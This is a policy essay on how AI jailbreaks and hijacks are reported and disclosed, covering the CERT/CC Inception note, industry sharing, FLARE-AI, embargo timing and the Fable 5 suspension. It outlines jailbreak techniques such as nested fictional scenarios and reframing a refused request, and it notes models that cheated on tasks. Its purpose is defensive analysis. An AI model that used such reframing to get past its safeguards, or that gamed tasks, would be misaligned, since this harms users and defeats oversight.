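In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled two jailbreaks that each worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) credits the first to David Kuzsmar and the second to Jacob Liddle. Kuzsmar's technique, called Inception, places a forbidden request inside a fictional scenario within another scenario. It affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's technique affected all of these except Meta AI.

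CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as Grok's vendor, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, giving the first five companies 50 days' notice and X 17. The note names Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both techniques but does not list Microsoft among the vendors, so readers cannot tell whether anyone told the company.

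DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in that list. CERT/CC records that it received none from the other six. Elsewhere in the note, however, CERT/CC writes that "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have replied privately, but users of Claude or Gemini could not learn from the note whether either product was still vulnerable.

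DeepSeek replied on 27 March. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing its "internal parameters" and "system prompt", but DeepSeek said the model had made these up and nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the issue a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". It promised to keep improving the model's security.

CERT/CC then listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first technique, even though the note's description includes DeepSeek among the affected products. DeepSeek had a point about the supposed leak, and the technique does fit the usual definition of a jailbreak. But the company disputed only what kind of flaw it was and did not deny that the technique gets past the model's safeguards. Anyone who reads only the status would probably conclude that the attack fails on DeepSeek.

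The note calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but warns that the risk is greater because they work on so many services. It gives no versions or success rates and lists no CVE for either technique.

### Ways of passing a report on

CERT/CC spared Kuzsmar and Liddle the work of contacting every company, and anyone can read its note for free. But a coordinator can't force a company to reply, and its staff still have to work out which companies to contact. In this case, the last notification went out more than a month after the first.

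Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to the most advanced AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks and poisoned training data among the flaws. Before the agreement, the Forum had less formally helped alert researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

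The agreement lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, for example to strengthen safeguards, design tests or repair their own systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Forum also had to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that each warning reaches the teams that can act on it.

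*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has published no figures on how many warnings led to a fix, or how quickly. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Both accounts may be true, since outsiders can't see a confidential exchange.

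The larger problem is that, as of May 2026, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. A warning about Inception through this channel would have reached the makers of five of the eight affected products, but not DeepSeek, Mistral AI or the company behind Grok. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. Independent finders are not part of the agreement, so they depend on a member to pass on their reports.

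0DIN, by contrast, takes reports from outsiders. It lists the jailbreak that imitates an application's instructions as disclosed on 19 March 2025 and published on 14 November, almost eight months later. The public version names the models and describes the technique in general terms. Paying customers get the full prompts, their variants, and signatures for detecting the attack. A company outside the Forum can therefore get the details it needs for testing if it can afford a subscription. Subscriptions also give 0DIN income that a public coordinator lacks, and a commercial reason not to publish everything.

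### FLARE-AI

After surveying 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues presented their own tool, also called FLARE-AI, in June 2026. They had found that researchers often did not know where to send a report, and that the information requested varied widely between forms. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

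FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of sending the report through its normal route, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which questions follow. For example, someone reporting a hijack would get questions about malicious use, but someone reporting an accidental fault would not. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

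The tool then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. Reporters can download it and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing. Or they can choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases, and the tool sends the report through those organisations' software interfaces or official email addresses. If the reporter names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests its developer and other relevant recipients.

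For Inception, a single submission could have gone to all the affected developers on the same day. It is unclear whether any of them would have responded, since six of the seven companies that CERT/CC notified have no statement in its note. FLARE-AI removes repeated paperwork for finders, but each recipient still decides whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability and how severe it is.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about FLARE-AI's form. In some sessions, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Their complaints included ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the tool's developers changed it in response. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues list both as future work. They also warn that a central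 channel for unfixed flaws could attract attackers, which is one reason the tool doesn't keep copies of reports.

Some routing partners have committed to connecting their systems to it. Large organisations will find this easier than small ones, which may lack the staff to integrate machine-readable reports.

### Makers and users of open-weight models

A finder can identify an open-weight model precisely, because the downloaded weights are a fixed file that other people can test too. In this respect, open-weight models suit the CVE system better than closed ones.

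Distributing the warning and the fix is harder. The maker can release an improved version but can't replace existing copies, and it may not know who has them. Other developers may have *fine-tuned* the weights (trained them further for a particular purpose) and released the result under a new name. A report about the original model could easily fail to reach people using those versions. FLARE-AI can notify the original maker, but Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

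The existing networks also have few links to many model developers. iAfrica reports that open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, and it names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers whose open models cheated most on tasks. None of the three was part of the Forum's sharing agreement in May. Longpre and colleagues consulted Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, but no Chinese developer. However, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only company to give CERT/CC a public answer.

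The Forum's severity scale is of little use to these makers either. It compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get, including capable open-weight models whose safety training has been removed. As such models improve, a jailbreak of a closed model will tend to score lower. But a firm that runs an email assistant on an open-weight model needs to know whether a stranger can hijack the assistant, and that risk does not fall when other models improve.

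For now, such firms have to do much of the checking themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 model releases, which can help a firm choose a model. 0DIN has connected its scoring software to garak and PyRIT, two widely used open-source tools for attacking one's own AI systems. A firm can use these tools to test its own copy of a model without waiting for the maker, and it can limit the agent's permissions even if nobody repairs the weights.

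## When should the details of an attack be published?

A firm needs the details of a known attack to test whether its copy of a model resists it, but attackers need the same details to carry out the attack. People who discover attacks have handled this conflict in three main ways.

Some researchers publish the method after a set deadline, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero does this with ordinary software. The policy makes sense if vendors delay without outside pressure, if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, and if users can do something useful with the details.

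Others disclose only that the flaw exists, which products it affects and how severe it is. This works only if the disclosure gives users enough detail to act on without letting attackers reconstruct the method.

The strictest policy is to withhold the method indefinitely, so that only the finder, the vendor and perhaps a few trusted readers see it. This makes sense only if the method stays dangerous after the vendor's fix and other people are unlikely to discover it.

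All three policies assume the finder wants the flaw fixed, which may not be true when the flaw is in a criminal's attack tool.

### The case for publication

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that disclosures of machine learning vulnerabilities should aim more at users and less at vendors, because vendors often have no good fix. Their main example is that subtle noise in a picture can fool an image classifier. The winning model in a competition to fix this weakness was trained on over a billion additional images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI once left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

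When a vendor can't or won't fix a flaw, its users remain at risk. If finders wait for a patch before they tell anyone else, those users may never hear of the flaw. If a firm learns that attackers can direct its assistant through planted emails, it can remove the assistant's permission to send messages the same day. To do that, the firm has to know how the attack gets in and what it achieves, but it rarely needs the attack's exact wording.

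Lohn and Hoffman went further and asked finders to release working attacks. Many firms customise their models, so a version number may not show whether a particular copy is vulnerable, and the firm has to try the attack to find out. They thought releasing attacks was fairly safe because attacks on machine learning were brittle and seldom worked outside the laboratory. That premise is weaker now, since CAISI's attack chain against ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time and SearchLeak needed a single click. Firms still need to test their own systems, but publishing working attacks is riskier than it was in 2022.

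Publication can also put pressure on vendors. PHP's maintainers knew about the memory problem behind PHP2Shell for two years, and Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes an organisation with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A private report with a working attack ended the delay, though a public deadline might have forced an earlier decision. xAI is a better example of a vendor that needed pressure. It stopped answering Adversa AI about the Grok attack, and it does not seem to have announced a fix even after publication.

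The third argument is that outsiders who know the original method can check the repair. *ShadowLeak* returned as a variant, *ZombieAgent*, which Radware found because it understood the first attack well enough to look for one. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which presents a jailbreak for models that handle more than text, favours publishing quickly with reproducible code over publishing a fuller evaluation six months later. The paper covers three models and deliberately proposes no defence, arguing that an untested one would make the problem look solved. That concern is fair, but it means developers start looking for a defence after attackers have the code.

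### The case against

A jailbreak may still work after a developer fixes it, either on another company's model or, slightly reworded, on the same one, whereas the published PHP attack no longer works on a server that has the patch. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, says that developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less harmful but cannot prevent them completely. A deadline meant to give the vendor time for a complete patch makes less sense if no complete patch is possible.

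Publishing a weak technique may also help attackers build a strong attack, because they can combine it with others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. But an attacker who already has that many techniques to combine may gain little from one more.

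Jailbreak techniques that anyone can look up still work on some models in use, but how much harm they do depends heavily on the model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. In the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, it rose by an average of about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones. Eight models are too few to settle the effect of size, and errors by the automated judges may explain some of the odd results.

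Lohn and Hoffman cite the British government's policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in such a product brings no security benefit. They warn that the same reasoning could apply to a great many machine-learning systems, leaving users unaware of the risk they had accepted.

### Three kinds of flaw

SearchLeak was a flaw on Microsoft's own servers, so once Microsoft had repaired it, Varonis could publish the method with little risk to customers. Other companies could then look for the same combination of weaknesses in their own products. Customers had nothing to install, so Varonis had no reason to wait the extra 30 days that Project Zero waits after a patch. Keeping the method secret indefinitely would mainly have protected Microsoft's reputation.

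Before such a repair, full details are of little use to customers, who can't patch the vendor's server. A notice is enough for them to stop using the feature or disconnect their mailbox. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder can publish a redacted account, as Adversa AI did. Before releasing the full method, the finder should probably try a few obvious variants of the attack, since a narrow repair may leave one of them working.

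Deciding when to publish is harder if a technique works on more than one model. Inception, the jailbreak that used one fictional scenario inside another, worked on eight products. If a finder publishes it once the first company has a fix, customers of the other seven are exposed. The countdown to publication should therefore start when the last affected developer hears of the flaw, with a limit so that one unresponsive company can't delay publication forever.

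This requires somebody to find the affected developers quickly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for instance, would automatically receive reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help finders publish with credit and report how long each model's fix took. Under either proposal, a finder could give the attack's wording to the developers who have to fix the vulnerability while keeping it from the public.

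With open weights, there is no date after which every copy is safe. This matters much more for hijacks than for jailbreaks, which people with the weights hardly need. Thousands of firms may run agents on the same weights, and they can restrict those agents only if they know about the attack. Secrecy also protects them for less time than it would with a closed model, because an attacker can practise on a private copy without limits or account bans. The best policy seems to be to publish the mechanism and the available defences early but withhold the text of the working attack while firms change their harnesses.

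### Has AI made the 90-day deadline obsolete?

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that the disclosure deadline rests on four assumptions that no longer hold, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The assumptions are that the finder is probably alone, that any other finders will be slow, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. He supports his argument with three cases.

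In April, Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy anything for free. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Later, with an AI model's help, he built a working attack in 30 minutes from newly released patches for the web library React. In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with the suppliers of Linux on a flaw called Dirty Frag. Outsiders who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any supplier had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

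Three anecdotes show that these things happen, but not how often. Anand picked them because they were striking, and bugs that only one person reported rarely get written about. The flaw that let people order goods for free is also one that many people might have found without AI. The React attack only knocked a test application offline, which is usually easier than taking control of a server. The Dirty Frag embargo was meant to last five days, so its failure is better evidence about the risk of sharing a secret among many suppliers than about the length of the deadline.

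The anecdote about the shop does show which number matters. Suppose that other people find a flaw independently at a steady rate of *r* a day, and that a share *h* of them are hostile. The probability that at least one hostile finder turns up within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*rht*).

Ten other people finding a flaw in six weeks is a rate of about 0.24 a day. If one finder in 50 is hostile (an invented figure), the chance that at least one hostile person finds the flaw is about 35% over a 90-day embargo and 13% over 30 days. If only one other person would find the flaw in a year, the chance over 90 days is about 0.5%. A long embargo is therefore a serious risk for easily found flaws and a small one for obscure ones. A vendor that gets several reports of the same bug should hurry.

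In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, from a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial to discover and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Coopersmith adds that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers seem to agree. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that agents can build an attack from public clues about a flaw.

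Anand's claim about patches also has firmer evidence. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes how Anthropic's security team used Claude Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working attacks, each of which took hours and cost roughly $2,000.

It is less clear whether real attackers have become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, cites the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset that pairs 3,549 flaws with attacks on them. The median time from disclosure to the first attack fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* cautions that this doesn't prove AI was the cause, and that the zero partly reflects rounding to whole days. Recent years are also bound to look faster, because a flaw disclosed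 in 2026 can't yet have gone 771 days before its first attack.

By contrast, a November 2026 survey of AI in vulnerability research, also titled *SoK* but unrelated to the earlier one on prompt injection, finds that neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to fix has noticeably shortened. Google fixed Chrome vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days, recorded a median of 148 days in its latest quarter. That is the highest in the series, but the quarter covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

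Vendors as a group have not become much faster at fixing flaws, and a shorter deadline would help only if they could meet it. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May 2026. The maintainers had patched 75, and several had asked the company to slow down. Publishing the rest on a tight schedule would have exposed users without giving the maintainers more time or staff.

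AI may eventually write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws under varied conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Stronger models have come out since, so the results may already understate what AI can do. Rushing to patch can also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, connect it with a week of outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other organisations, although in most cases the link is only suspected.

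Anand's case is strongest against the 30 days that Project Zero waits after a patch. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch in hours, withholding the written explanation gives users little protection. This argument mostly doesn't apply to a model on its developer's own servers, because outsiders have no patch to study, though somebody else could still find the same attack. The 90 days allowed before a patch seem defensible as an upper limit for difficult repairs but too long for easy ones. Anthropic's planned 30-day limit, with extensions for hard fixes, reflects this distinction.

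### The PHP embargo

The PHP flaws tested a long embargo while AI tools were searching the same code. The first known public leak came on 20 October 2026, 70 days after Calif reported the flaws on 11 August. According to @IT's timeline, all the known breaches happened in the last 23 hours before the release.

Anand was right about parallel discovery in this case. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reports that Wiz began its own investigation on 19 August and sent PHP its findings five days later. But a 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported another attack route. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the work took two months because PHP's engine needed major changes. Publishing in September would probably have left tens of millions of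 servers exposed with no complete fix.

The embargo did not prevent every attacker from learning of the flaw. The attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October came before all the known leaks, so the attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone who had been told in confidence. Independent discovery would be a reason for shorter embargoes, while a private leak would be a reason to tell fewer people.

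Attacks multiplied after the release. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before it, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Few attempts succeeded. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) explained that servers place code at random positions in memory, which made most of the public attack programs unreliable. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported a handful of confirmed break-ins. At least one was serious. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an intruder combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls and get into a US government-affiliated network.

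The first leak seems to have been an honest mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant who posted the identifiers had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and the contact had heard it from someone else. Chainguard released the fix early on purpose. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not only customers. As Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out, the rules for sharing such secrets are not legally binding and work only because the participants want them to.

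A defence can reveal the flaw it protects against. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises another company for switching on a network-wide filter before the release, because attackers can send test requests, see which ones the filter blocks and infer what it targets. Fastly sells competing protection, but the reasoning is sound. It also applies to AI models, since anyone with an account can probe a new filter by varying a prompt.

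An embargo also depends on the finder choosing to report the flaw. In the Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, Goldstein of Vanderbilt University calls the PHP case close to the best possible outcome because the finder did report it. Someone who uses an open-weight model to find the next such flaw and wants to exploit it won't report it, so no disclosure deadline will apply.

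### Redacted reports and vetted readers

Many finders publish one version of their work and keep a fuller one for selected readers. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in language model systems, formally divides its material this way and gives the affected companies the full transcripts so that they can fix their products and later check that the flaw has not returned. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general strategies that worked but not the wording. Its author notified none of the three companies, because the strategies were already well known. That seems a mistake, since a company might still have used the exact prompts to improve its filters.

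| Source | What the public gets | What is restricted | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | The method in outline, and the results | Exact prompts, templates and code | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| *Unvalidated Trust* | Sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures | Full transcripts, and which provider each model belongs to | Peer reviewers and affected companies |
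| *ADVERSA* | General strategies | Exact prompts and two of the test objectives | Researchers who ask the author |
| 0DIN | A summary, the affected models and dates | Full prompts, variants and detection signatures | Paying customers |

Maple and colleagues have a second reason for secrecy. If developers knew the exact attacks, they could train their models to pass the benchmark without making them safer in general. But secrecy also means that most readers have to take the results on trust. A finder can also publish a measure of severity without revealing any prompts. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them.

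Redaction is harder for jailbreaks than for software flaws because an attacker often needs little more than the idea. The public part of 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Patent Litigation Framing" Tactic* leaves out the prompts, but a skilled reader could start experimenting from the title alone. Removing the working text probably hinders attackers more when a planted instruction has to pass through several specific components, as in SearchLeak.

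Delaying publication is another compromise. In February, 0DIN (2026) published a notice about a jailbreak that affected 13 models from seven companies and had been disclosed in July 2025. Someone who finds a software flaw can explain it at once and hold back the attack code until most users have updated. Holding back the code would have achieved little for the PHP flaw, because other people's attack code was circulating within hours, long before most servers had the patch.

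Vetting requires deciding who gets access. Saini (2026), in *AI Openness*, criticises a growing business in which companies collect flaws found by AI, develop fixes in secret and deliver them to subscribers or approved members before the public. The companies justify this on the grounds that attackers can quickly study a published patch. But a small firm that runs the same software may be unable to pay or qualify, so it stays exposed after larger firms have the fix. One of Saini's examples is Athena, a service that Chainguard launched in June 2026, four months before it broke the PHP embargo.

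## What can governments demand or do when a flaw is reported?

People who find a flaw can choose who receives their report, but they can't control what a government does once it learns of the flaw. In June 2026, a private report about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Although the report described a jailbreak rather than a hijack, the case shows that one private report can lead to the withdrawal of a widely used model.

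### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the public could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'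 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. that day, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

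On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### The evidence on each side

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had separately reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and it described the results as a small number of minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

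Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues. Some of it was open-source code with known flaws, and some was new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and through several manual steps they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs.

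Fable 5 refused one request and then did much of the same work when the request was described differently, so "bypass" seems a fair word, and Anthropic uses it too. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day. It is harder to judge how useful the bypass was to an attacker.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the report, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the examples in the report were harmless. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because it might have achieved more on difficult code that only a Mythos-class model can analyse. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it published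 no results for harder targets.

The administration's public case came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

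In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, does such assessments, but he did not describe this one. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with an emergency unless the evaluation concerned something other than the jailbreak.

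Amazon's report set off the suspension, but it might have led only to a repair if relations between the government and Anthropic had been calmer. The White House had already threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released.

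Anthropic eventually made a fix by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had correctly predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, but she was wrong that it could not meaningfully be fixed.

### Export controls as a way to recall a model

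The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told Congress that other departments don't necessarily review these letters as they do licence applications, and they did not review this one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to providing access to them.

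Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law reaches that far. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights or the source code. The bureau has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers and so extracts some of its abilities. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreign nationals exempt finished programs. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

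Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. But the government keeps its powers under other laws, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

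Export controls would be a poor response to most hijacks. They restrict who may receive a model, to keep it from people who might misuse it. A hijack endangers legitimate users, and a ban on foreign users would leave Americans exposed. The Fable 5 order provided protection only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

### CNAS's proposal

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a standing process for such cases in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The first step is a monthly meeting where CAISI, the NSA and model developers review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

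CAISI and the NSA would also receive reports of new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models, inform the rest of the government and decide what could safely be made public. They would rate its severity on four scales:

- *Universality*: whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields.
- *Depth*: whether it works only for a single exchange, or also in longer conversations and when the model acts as an agent.
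- *Unlocks*: how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is, compared with what people can already get elsewhere.
- *Diffusion*: how many people have the jailbreak or could reproduce it.

The government's response would depend on the rating. It could range from a patch to cutting off public access, with broader changes to the safeguards or identity checks on users in between. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their own defences, which would be useful even if the model can't be fixed.

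On the public evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would have scored low on universality and unlocks, and low on diffusion while only Amazon, Anthropic and a few officials had it. Those ratings suggest a patch was the appropriate response. Testing the attack on other models would have been the most useful step, because the two sides disagreed about how other models compared. The testing could have been quick, since Anthropic was already reporting such comparisons on the day of the order.

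The CNAS proposal has no deadlines, no appeal for the developer and no severity level at which officials may withdraw a model. CNAS also says that the process would inform the government's decisions without making them, so officials could still ignore a low rating. The proposal concerns jailbreaks, and to handle hijacks it would need to add at least one scale to its four, to rate what the affected agents can reach.

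### Would such a response discourage reports?

People who rely on a model now have a reason to keep quiet about its flaws. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. Developers have a stronger reason for caution. If a report can lead to a suspension within a day, a company may prefer that finders tell nobody else, especially not a government. Since June, companies have had more reason to resist Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal that finders under confidentiality agreements be allowed to notify governments.

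The opposite incentive also exists, because a company could gain by reporting a competitor's jailbreak to officials who may not be able to judge how serious it is.

Export rules have discouraged useful security work before. Moussouris helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, after its members added controls on "intrusion software" in 2013. The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and winning exemptions for defenders took years. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the Fable 5 controls, partly because they use such models to find and fix flaws.

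None of this shows that people have reported fewer jailbreaks since June, and nobody seems to have measured whether they have. The suspension led Anthropic to make reporting easier. The company opened its public programme for cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

There is also a good argument for letting officials act before a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the public depends on the vendor during the embargo, and vendors sometimes do nothing. xAI did nothing about the attack on Grok for at least 11 weeks. If a jailbreak let novices attack hospitals, waiting 90 days would be indefensible. A hosted model is also easier to suspend than ordinary software, because its developer can switch it off within hours and restore it later.

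Anthropic accepts much of this. In its 12 June statement, it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about procedure. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks. If emergency suspensions instead lapsed after a few days unless government testers had reproduced the attack and given written reasons, officials could still act quickly on a severe report, and finders and developers would have less to fear from a minor one.

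### Duties to report

The main legal duties to report begin when somebody attacks or harm occurs, so a finder's private report usually doesn't trigger them.

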